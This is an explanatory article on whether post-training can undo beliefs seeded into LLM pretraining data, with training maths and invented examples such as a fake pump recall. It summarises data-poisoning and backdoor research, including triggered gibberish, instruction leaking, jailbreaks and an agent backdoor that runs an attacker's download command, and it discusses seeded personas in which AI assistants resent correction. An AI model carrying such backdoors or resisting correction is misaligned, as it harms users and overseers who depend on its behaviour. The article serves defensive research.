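# Why developers can only use post-training to counter seeded beliefs they know exist

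## Seeded beliefs, post-training and the argument in outline

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it scraped from the web. Post-training is all the training after that, in which developers use material they have chosen to turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

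Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get text into the pretraining corpus. Seeding means publishing text to change what future models believe or how they behave. Suspected cases include the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites. How much seeding matters depends partly on how much of it developers can undo afterwards. According to one argument, post-training undoes seeding only where the developer has found it and built training data to counter it. If that is right, many scattered seeders have an advantage over a developer who does not know what to look for.

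### The stages of training

In pretraining, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a document, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to reduce the error. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

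where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Truth does not appear in that formula. Training lowers the error on a false sentence exactly as it does on a true one, by making the sentence more probable. What protects a model from most falsehoods is that the rest of the corpus contradicts them, and on an obscure subject there may be very little else in the corpus.

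These corpora are too large for anyone to read. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At that scale, developers rely on software to clean the data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models lists a web crawler, deduplication and filtering by classifiers, followed by "substantial post-training" toward the values in the company's constitution for Claude.

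Post-training usually starts with supervised finetuning. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of prompts paired with example answers that show what a good response looks like. People wrote these answers for early assistants, but other models now generate many of the examples.

In preference training, a person or a model marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes a common version, direct preference optimization, in which each training item consists of a question, a preferred answer and a less preferred one. An older version trains a separate reward model to predict people's rankings and then uses its scores in reinforcement learning.

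In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a reward model or a simple rule, such as one that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The developer supplies tasks and a way of grading, but nobody has to write the right response.

Post-training takes much less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that for GPT-3, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation used in pretraining. The largest Olmo 3 model spent about 47 days in pretraining and 9 in post-training. Post-training can still change a model a great deal. Human raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The argument about seeding concerns which parts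 of a model's behavior post-training changes.

### Three invented examples

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) adopts a working definition on which a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set stricter criteria for a deep belief. The model should use the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally in a way that resembles how it represents true statements. One of their test claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They checked whether a model with that belief would use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

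A seeded belief is a claim that a model treats as true, in its answers or actions, because of seeded text. Suppose there is a small manufacturer called Dunmarrow Pumps, and seeders publish pages falsely claiming that it recalled an irrigation pump in 2019 after the casings cracked. A model that has absorbed the claim might steer a farmer away from the pump, or list the recall as a risk for someone considering buying the company, even if neither asked about recalls.

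Claims like this one are probably easy to implant. Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs by synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on generated documents that present a claim as true. Beliefs in conceivable falsehoods, such as an invented news event, mostly formed and persisted when challenged with arguments. Beliefs in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were brittle. For each claim, they took a model that had already been through post-training and finetuned it on 40,000 documents about the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The results of such concentrated training are good evidence about how a belief behaves once a model has it, but weaker evidence about how easily scattered web pages would implant it.

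A seeded persona is a character or set of dispositions that a model takes on because of seeded text. For the running example, suppose that seeders publish stories and essays in which AI assistants resent correction and defend their mistakes when users point them out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of why such stories could influence a model even though they are not instructions to it. On their view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Any text about AI assistants in the corpus is then evidence about what this character is like. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training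 example had demonstrated this.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea in pretraining by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying what the corpus said about AI. When about 1% of the tokens came from documents in which AIs behave badly, the pretrained model chose the misaligned option in 51% of the test scenarios those documents covered, against 45% without them. The documents made no difference on other scenarios. Documents about AIs behaving well had a much larger effect and cut the rate to 9%. So text about AI does shape the character, but the harmful documents had a small, narrow effect in this experiment, and 1% of a corpus is far more than a small seeder could supply.

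Conditional seeded content takes effect only when a trigger is present, meaning a particular word, topic or situation. Suppose a user asks a model whether the tap water in Kuldoja, an invented Estonian town, is safe to drink. The model wrongly answers no in Estonian but answers correctly in English. This could happen without anyone designing it, simply because the seeders wrote in Estonian. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that false claims from continued pretraining spread to new tasks but showed up more weakly in other languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language with little text online may also be easier to saturate.

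### Seeding is different from retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a false claim that its model never learned, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and add what they find to the model's input. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights. Türkoğlu describes a test in which a system answered questions about world leaders using a copy of Wikipedia from 2016. It answered correctly for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping in a different copy changed its answers without any retraining.

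If a page about the Dunmarrow recall ranks high in search results, a chatbot may repeat the story but stop once the page disappears. A seeded belief stays in the model's weights after every such page is gone, and it shows up in answers when search is switched off. The same page can appear in search results now and enter a training corpus next year.

From outside, a seeded belief and a retrieval problem are easy to confuse. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analyzed 18,263 responses from four AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. It found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The paper attributes these differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, although the pattern looks much like Kuldoja's water, a problem confined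 to one language. An earlier audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, similarly concluded that chatbots cited Pravda sites mostly on narrow questions that reputable sources had left unanswered. In cases like these, there may be no belief in the weights to correct, and the fix belongs in the search component or in how the model weighs what it finds.

### The argument

Override, in what follows, means post-training that stops a seeded belief or persona from affecting what the model says and does. The model need not lose every trace of it. The argument then has five steps:

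1. Post-training directly changes only what its data and grading reach.
2. The developer chooses that data and grading.
3. Training on other things does not reliably correct a seeded belief by generalization.
4. So reliable override needs a target, that is, a particular belief, persona or behavior that the developer has identified.
5. Finding targets costs more than planting them.

For post-training to "reach" a belief in the sense of premise 1, some prompt has to make the belief relevant, and the example answer, the preference or the grade has to count against it. The supervised finetuning data that Tice and colleagues used contains 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and probably none concerns a given small pump maker. Even if one did, the grader would have to know that the recall never happened, and a grading model trained on the same web pages could easily share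 the belief. The word "directly" in the premise allows for indirect effects, since all of a model's behavior depends on the same weights and training on one subject can therefore change answers on another.

Premise 2 roughly describes current practice. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, contrast a pretraining corpus that outsiders can write into with post-training data that developers usually curate in private. The Olmo 3 team, for example, built its post-training sets around mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Developers choose this kind of data without writing or checking every line, since other models produce much of it. Private curation keeps most seeders out of post-training, but it also limits post-training to what somebody thought to include.

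The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which only experiments can settle. Models sometimes generalize very broadly from their training. Marks and colleagues discuss results in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm humans, and they explain this as a change in the Assistant's character. If they are right, premise 3 might be false for personas but true for facts, because the three invented examples should respond differently to general alignment training, meaning post-training toward helpful, honest and harmless conduct that is not aimed at any seeded content. The assistant that resents correction conflicts with nearly everything such training rewards, so it may well fade even if nobody has noticed it. Belief in the Dunmarrow recall conflicts with none of it, and an honest assistant that holds this belief will report the recall as fact. The claim about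 Kuldoja's water could survive even a training example written against it, if the example is in English and the correction does not carry over to Estonian.

Step 4 follows if the first three premises hold. Targeted override is override against an identified belief, persona or behavior, and the target can be specific or vague. A developer may know the exact claim about Dunmarrow, or only that someone is spreading stories about pump makers, or only that seeding happens in general. The argument does not establish how vague a target can be before data built against it stops working. It covers only post-training. A developer could instead clean the corpus and pretrain again from scratch, which Graf and colleagues warn may be necessary, but that is expensive and also requires some idea of what to remove.

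Premise 5 is independent of the rest. Even if the first four are all true, the developer could still have the advantage if auditing a model (searching it for unreported behavior) were easy and thorough. That is doubtful because each seeder knows the one claim it wants to plant, while the developer has to search among all the claims that anyone might have planted. Diffuse seeders, who are many, small and uncoordinated or hard to trace, make the search harder because finding one gives little help in finding the next. But much of what seeders publish never gets into a corpus, and they cannot test the result before the model is released.

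### Impossible, unreliable or merely expensive

The conclusion that developers can only counter seeded beliefs they know about has three versions of differing strength, which are easy to confuse.

Taken literally, the claim means that developers cannot use post-training to override a seeded belief they don't know exists. That requires a much stronger premise 3, that training on other things *never* corrects a seeded belief, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Graf and colleagues have already found a good candidate. In their larger models, ordinary supervised finetuning removed most of a preference they had planted, even though none of the data was aimed at it.

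A more careful version of the claim is that post-training cannot reliably override seeded beliefs the developer does not know about. General training removes some seeded content and leaves the rest, and the developer cannot tell in advance what will remain. Only success across many kinds of belief, persona and trigger, including ones the trainers had not heard of, would refute this. The record so far is mixed. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor (behavior that appears only when its trigger is present) that survived clean post-training in their largest model.

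The weakest version of the claim is that a developer could override a seeded belief without knowing about it, given enough broad training and searching, but that knowing the target saves money. This could be true even if premise 3 is false. Showing that untargeted override costs no more than targeted override would refute it.

Each version of the claim has to be tested against the evidence separately, because each has different implications for what developers should do. If developers cannot override a seeded belief without knowing it exists, general alignment training does nothing against unknown seeding, and they should put all their effort into detection. If overriding unknown beliefs is possible but unreliable, general training is worth having but cannot replace detection. If it is only expensive, a developer with enough money can do it, but a small one fine-tuning somebody else's model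 probably cannot.

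## Why post-training leaves alone what its data does not reach

According to premise 1, post-training directly changes only what its data and grading reach. The rules for updating a model's parameters make this nearly true by definition. It is harder to say how far training on one subject changes answers about another. If these side effects are large and tend to make answers more accurate, premise 1 does little to help seeders.

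### What a single update changes

Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. In supervised finetuning the developer supplies both, and each training step changes the parameters by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the logarithm of the answer's probability would rise if that parameter increased. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In practice developers average the gradients over a batch of examples, but every term comes from a prompt and an answer in the data. If no example relates to Dunmarrow Pumps, the rule includes no gradient for an answer about Dunmarrow.

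Reinforcement learning has no example answer. Its aim, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, write it, is to maximize the expected reward

$$V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

averaged over the training prompts. Here $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score for answer $y$, and the expectation runs over answers that the model itself generates. A common way to do this is to sample $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the same prompt, score them, and apply

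$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average of the $n$ scores. Answers that score above average become more likely and the others less likely. Algorithms in this family, known as policy-gradient methods, differ in how they scale and limit the step.

A prompt that the developer never samples contributes nothing here either. A sampled prompt also contributes nothing if all its answers get the same score, because then every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero. Suppose a training prompt asks for advice on irrigation pumps, and all 16 sampled answers warn about the Dunmarrow recall, which never happened. The parameters stay the same whether the grader misses the false claim and gives every answer full marks or detects it and gives every answer zero.

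Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The length of the expected gradient for a prompt obeys

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6 \, L \, \gamma(x;\theta) \, \sigma(x;\theta)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs can react to a change in its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If nearly all the answers are equally bad, the gradient is close to zero although there is plenty to improve, and the paper names reversing an existing behavior as a case where this is likely. In three of seven text-generation datasets it found many prompts of this kind, and reinforcement learning did little for them.

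Supervised finetuning avoids the problem because the example answer comes from outside the model. On some of the datasets, after a short round of supervised finetuning on 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised finetuning on all of them. The experiments used small, old models (GPT-2 and T5), but the theorem holds for models of any size. The theorem makes premise 1 somewhat stronger than it looked. To reach a seeded belief, reinforcement learning needs a relevant prompt, a well-informed grader, and a model that occasionally gives an answer without the belief.

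Direct preference optimization has a related gap. If the preferred and rejected answers both mention the recall, their effects on that part of the text largely cancel.

### The penalty for straying from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning so that the model does not drift into strange text that happens to score well. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

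Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how much weight this divergence gets.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the distribution $p^*$ that maximizes this expression satisfies

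$$\frac{p^*(a \mid x)}{p^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}.$$

If the grader scores the two answers equally, the last factor is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A model that was nine times as likely to report the Dunmarrow recall as to deny it before post-training would still be nine times as likely afterward. The penalty preserves whatever the starting model learned, whether from an encyclopedia or from a seeder.

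The same formula shows that a grader that recognized the belief as false could largely correct it. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring the denial half a point higher multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, so the model would deny the recall about 94% of the time. This is the best that training could reach in principle. An actual run has to get there through sampled answers, so it still faces the problem of equal scores along the way.

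### How other answers can still move

After a small step on the example $(x, y)$, the probability of some other answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the parameter-by-parameter products of the two gradients. If it is positive, training on $y$ also makes $y'$ more likely. If it is negative, $y'$ becomes less likely, and if it is zero, the probability of $y'$ does not change. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this approximation to work out which training examples helped or hurt a given prediction. The approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, so it requires small steps.

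*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same idea to finetuned language models. In its equation, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, training on one prompt changes the model's answers to another prompt by a product of three factors. One depends on the model's current probabilities for the other prompt, another contains the inner products between the two prompts' gradients, and the third is the model's error on the training example, which shrinks as the model learns the training answer. Training on an example the model already gets right therefore changes its other answers very little, even if the example is closely related to a seeded belief.

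Suppose a toy model has only three parameters, with numbers chosen for illustration. The developer has found one false story, that Dunmarrow recalled a garden pump in 2021, and trains the model to deny it. The gradient of that training example is $g = (3, 4, 0)$. The model also holds three seeded beliefs that the developer has not found. For each one, it initially assigns a 10% probability to the correct answer and 90% to the seeded one, so the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, start at about $-2.2$. Let $h$ be the gradient of these log-odds for a given belief. If the gradients stay the same over 20 training steps at a learning rate of 0.01, training changes the log-odds by $20 \times 0.01 \times (g \cdot h)$.

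| Seeded belief the developer has not found | $h$ | $g \cdot h$ | Change in log-odds | Probability of correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmarrow recalled an irrigation pump in 2019 (closely related) | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | +4.8 | 93% |
| A different pump maker recalled a product (weakly related) | (0, 1, 5) | 4 | +0.8 | 20% |
| Kuldoja's tap water is unsafe, asked in Estonian (unrelated) | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 10% |

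So the developer corrects the irrigation pump story without having heard of it, slightly weakens the story about the other company, and leaves the one about Kuldoja's water unchanged.

A small inner product can still matter if enough examples share it. If the developer trained for 200 steps on varied examples, each with an inner product of 4 with the story about the other pump maker, the log-odds would rise by 8 and the model would almost always answer correctly. If half of those examples had an inner product of −4 instead, the effects would cancel. Premise 3, that training on other things does not reliably correct a seeded belief, therefore depends on the combined effect of all the examples in an ordinary post-training set. For a typical seeded belief, their inner products must be too small, or too mixed in sign, to overturn it. That seems more plausible for the pump recall than for the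 persona that resents correction.

### Measurements in real models

Gradients change during training, so the toy calculation could fail over a long run. But *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that during finetuning of language models, the overall pattern of gradient inner products changed in size but kept nearly the same direction, with a similarity to the starting pattern above 0.99. Inner products at the start of finetuning should therefore be a fair guide to the effects of the rest of it.

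The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* They edited single facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 by changing selected parameters, then checked whether related facts changed to match. For example, an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen should also change the model's answer about his main language to Arabic. Direct edits typically work more than 90% of the time, but the success rate on related facts rarely exceeds 50%. The cosine similarity of the two facts' gradients (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) predicted fairly well which related facts would change, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This doesn't show that gradient similarity causes the changes, and the correlation disappeared for facts that the edit should have left alone.

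Their failed cases matter more for seeding. In a bilingual Chinese and English model, the gradients of the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero, and edits in one language mostly did not carry over to the other. Kuldoja's water is the same kind of case. Negation failed in the opposite way. After the edit, the models also answered "Syria" when completing a sentence about which country DiCaprio is *not* a citizen of, and the gradients of the fact and its negation were very similar. In these models, the inner product evidently depended more on wording than on logic. A correction that says Dunmarrow did not recall its pump shares most of its words with the seeded claim, so in a model like these it might strengthen the claim. Newer models may well handle negation better.

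Training can also have large side effects, so it isn't literally true that it leaves everything else alone. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on false replacements for known facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then tested the models on other facts they had previously answered correctly, up to five links away in a graph of related facts. In most of the pairs they examined, about 35% of these answers became wrong.

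That does not help a developer much, because a seeded belief is corrected only if the model moves toward one particular answer, while any wrong answer counts as damage to a true fact. Nothing in this experiment suggests that side effects favor the truth. Facts with widely referenced answers also flipped more often than facts with obscure ones. If seeded beliefs behave the same way, a claim about a small manufacturer is less likely than most to change by accident.

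A developer could in principle calculate which beliefs a training set will disturb before using it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reduces the computation this takes by comparing the model's internal representations of two facts at a single layer, without computing gradients. But a developer can only do this for facts it can write down, and it can't write down a seeded claim it doesn't know about.

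### The first experiments on poisoned pretraining

The gradient argument does not establish how large the sum is for real seeded text and real post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the first direct test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. The poisoning rate, the share of the corpus that the attacker supplied, was 0.1%. They then post-trained every model on clean public datasets for helpfulness and safety, using supervised finetuning followed by direct preference optimization.

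The researchers tried four attacks, each in separate models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The fourth had no trigger and is the closest to a seeded belief. It covered 50 comparisons between competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The poison was a set of dialogues in which an assistant always favored the attacker's choice, which was always wrong in the factual comparisons. The researchers scored this attack on questions held out from the poison, checking whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the attacker's choice than to one favoring the alternative.

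After post-training, the poisoned models favored the attacker's choice more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the size of the effect only in bar charts without printed values, but their scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the poison changed the outcome for at most about a quarter of the comparisons. That is a moderate effect for so much poisoned data, since 0.1% of the corpus is roughly a million tokens per comparison. But many of the factual claims contradicted information repeated throughout the rest of the corpus, which would not be true of a claim about Dunmarrow.

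Zhang and colleagues count an attack as having "survived" if poisoned and unpoisoned models still differ measurably after post-training. They found it hard to measure most of the attacks before post-training and give only examples from that stage, so their results do not show how much of each belief post-training removed. The gibberish backdoor gave the clearest result. When the trigger was present, post-trained models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time, and the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. None of the clean data contained the trigger, so no update acted on the backdoor directly.

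The jailbreak was the exception, since poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones, even with the trigger. Comparing it with the seeded beliefs gives us almost no evidence about what safety data can override, because post-training had hardly anything to remove. According to the published version of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the models could not reliably produce the jailbreak even before safety training, perhaps because they were too weak to answer an unsafe request coherently after so little pretraining. The 2024 preprint had concluded instead that ordinary safety finetuning overwrites the backdoor. That explanation would have supported premise 1, because safety training addresses harmful requests directly but does not cover printers or mountains.

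Later that year, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) partially replicated this work in *Train Once, Answer All*. They ran ten unrelated experiments in a single pretraining run to save computation, mainly using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. The experiments included the gibberish and instruction-leaking backdoors, and both worked. But they tested the model before any post-training and left out the attack on beliefs, so their results confirm that small amounts of text can plant a backdoor and don't show whether it survives post-training.

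Another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments complicates the idea that unrelated training leaves earlier learning intact. They tracked how well the model predicted batches of text after seeing them once. Prediction improved sharply at first, then decayed to the level of a model that had never seen the text, although nothing in the later training targeted it. Similarly, benchmark questions that appeared only four times in training left an advantage of about one percentage point, compared with 19 points for questions that appeared 144 times. Many small, unrelated updates can evidently gradually erase what a model has barely learned. However, this happened over tens of thousands of pretraining steps, and the experiments above used far more than four copies of the poison.

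### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues extended the test from conversation to agents that carry out tasks by issuing shell commands. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them as agents. The planted backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. In the more effective of two versions, the trigger was a type of file path that could easily occur in a user's own request. Poisoned data again made up 0.1% of the corpus.

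Clean post-training had three stages. The first was supervised finetuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them on terminal commands and coding, plus about 15,000 on safety. The second was direct preference optimization on some 9,400 safety comparisons, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 automatically checked shell tasks. After each stage, the researchers measured the backdoor on about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger. They drew 32 responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command. The table gives the averages for the 4-billion-parameter model over three training runs, and also the rate for single responses.

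| Stage | At least one success in 32 responses | Success per single response |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| After supervised finetuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| After preference optimization | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The headline figure of about 92% thus corresponds to roughly an even chance on any one response, which is bad enough for an agent that may meet the trigger many times a day. The controls tie the behavior to the poison, since unpoisoned models never produced the command and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to requests without the trigger. Poisoned and unpoisoned models did about equally well on ordinary tasks.

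Supervised finetuning made the attack much *more* successful. After pretraining, the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive their tasks, so it rarely issued any sensible command. Finetuning taught it to act in that format, and the planted association carried over. The two later stages made almost no difference. This fits their update rules, because no training prompt contained the trigger, so neither stage compared the attacker's command with a better one. The reference model in preference optimization was also a frozen copy of the finetuned model, which already contained the backdoor. However, both stages were small, and a heavier round of either might have done more.

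Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents. The first kind were dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The second kind were ordinary prose, such as manuals or change logs, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. In the model with 4 billion parameters, after all three stages, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the dialogue version on 3.2%.

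One suggested explanation is that the dialogues teach a pattern of response, while the prose teaches a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean conversations can overwrite the pattern because they train the model to respond differently in similar situations. But training can show the model how to use its tools without correcting the belief, and the model then applies its new skill to what it already takes to be true. The gradients from clean conversations would have a large inner product with those for the planted pattern of response and a small one with those for the planted fact.

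If this explanation is right, it helps seeders, since most web pages contain plain assertions. But nobody has tested it. The dialogue version scored 0.0% after pretraining and never rose above a few percent, so the results don't show finetuning erasing it. Its effect may never have carried over from the conversation formats in the poison to the different one used in deployment. Dialogue poison also isn't fragile in general, because Zhang and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with dialogues in borrowed formats and it survived almost perfectly.

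It is also unclear how far the result extends. The attacker's command was a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behavior that varies with the situation would last as well. A belief about a pump recall would have to vary in this way, appearing in anything from a purchasing recommendation to a list of business risks. Their largest model is also tiny by current standards. The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But results at the smaller sizes varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion.

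Other experiments do not show the same trend. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size except for leaked instructions. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend, as ordinary finetuning removed most of the planted preference in their larger models. One possible reason is that a general preference can come up in many ordinary conversations, so clean data has more chances to counter it, whereas none of the clean examples in the agent experiment contained the trigger.

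## Building training data against a belief that has been identified

No post-training prompt in Hu and colleagues' experiments contained the backdoor's trigger, but a developer who knew the trigger could have included it. Once a developer has found a seeded belief, the remaining problem is what to put in the training data. The kind of data they can build depends on how much they know about the belief, which can range from its exact wording to a vague suspicion.

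### How much the developer knows

The table gives four levels of knowledge, from the most to the least specific.

| What the developer knows | Example | Data it can build |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and its trigger | The model calls Kuldoja's tap water unsafe when someone asks in Estonian | Estonian prompts about the water with correct answers or preference pairs, and tests with and without the trigger |
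| The behavior but not the trigger | A user sends a screenshot of the warning, and the developer cannot reproduce it | Correct answers about the water in every setting the developer can think of |
| Only the topic or the source | Someone is spreading false stories about pump makers, or one seeder runs a known group of websites | Questions about every pump maker, or every claim on those sites, with answers checked against reliable records |
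| Only that someone may have seeded something | No particular sign | Nothing aimed at a belief, only training in general habits such as checking obscure claims |

A developer who knows both the claim and the trigger can train the model in the situation where it goes wrong. Without knowing the trigger, the developer can easily run a training job that changes nothing. If the developer writes 500 correct answers about Kuldoja's water in English, where the model already answers correctly, the training run will look successful, but the model will keep telling Estonians not to drink the water. Removing behavior whose trigger is unknown is a separate and harder problem.

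A developer that can trace a group of websites to one seeder can extract every claim on them and check each one. This gives it many specific claims to train against, though the work grows with the number of claims. Knowing only the topic usually helps less, and how much it helps depends on whether the whole topic needs the same correction. "Answer questions about Taiwan instead of refusing" is one correction that covers thousands of questions. False stories about twenty pump makers need twenty corrections, and the developer has to find out the truth about each company.

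*R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, measured how well a few examples can teach a model a uniform behavior. It added censored answers about Taiwan to a standard set of 1,000 training examples and finetuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the combined set. With 10 added examples, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When all 10 ended in the same refusal, the rate was 98.5%. Some of the censorship also spread to other sensitive topics. The experiment taught censorship instead of removing it, but it suggests that a developer who knows only the topic can do a lot to reduce a habit of evasion, although correcting individual false facts takes far more data.

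### Collecting prompts on which the belief shows

Suppose the developer knows the exact claim, which is that Dunmarrow Pumps recalled an irrigation pump in 2019. The developer has to confirm that the recall never happened before it can write any correction. Its grading model may have learned the same claim, so it has to search the safety regulator's records and perhaps ask the company.

Next it needs prompts on which the belief shows. The obvious ones ask directly whether Dunmarrow ever recalled a pump, but few users will ask that. Slocum and colleagues tested implanted beliefs with three less direct kinds of prompt, which a developer could copy:

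- practical tasks to which the belief is relevant, such as writing a buying guide for irrigation pumps
- questions about a consequence of the belief, such as what an insurer should inspect on a farm with older Dunmarrow equipment
- rough estimates that the belief would change, such as the company's yearly spending on warranty claims

The developer would sample many answers to each prompt, then replace Dunmarrow's name with a comparable manufacturer's and sample again. Any model might list recalls among the risks of buying a pump company, so only the difference between the two sets of answers is evidence of the belief.

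The prompts should vary in how directly they relate to the claim. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that finetuning models on liberal or conservative conversations produced a political shift that weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected a separate task measuring gender bias. If corrections fade in a similar way, a model trained only on direct questions could deny the recall when asked and still leave Dunmarrow out of the buying guide.

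### Writing corrected answers and preference pairs

For most of these prompts, the best corrected answer doesn't mention the recall. A buying guide that says Dunmarrow never recalled its pump would be odd, and it would keep the company and the word "recall" together in the training data. An explicit denial belongs only where the user has raised the subject.

Preference pairs allow a finer correction. Direct preference optimization takes a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and lowers the quantity

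$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the reinforcement learning penalty above. The rejected answer enters with a minus sign, so training makes it less likely relative to the preferred one. If the developer takes an answer in which the model mentions the recall, deletes that sentence and uses the two versions as a pair, most of the difference between them lies in the false claim, and so does most of the training effect.

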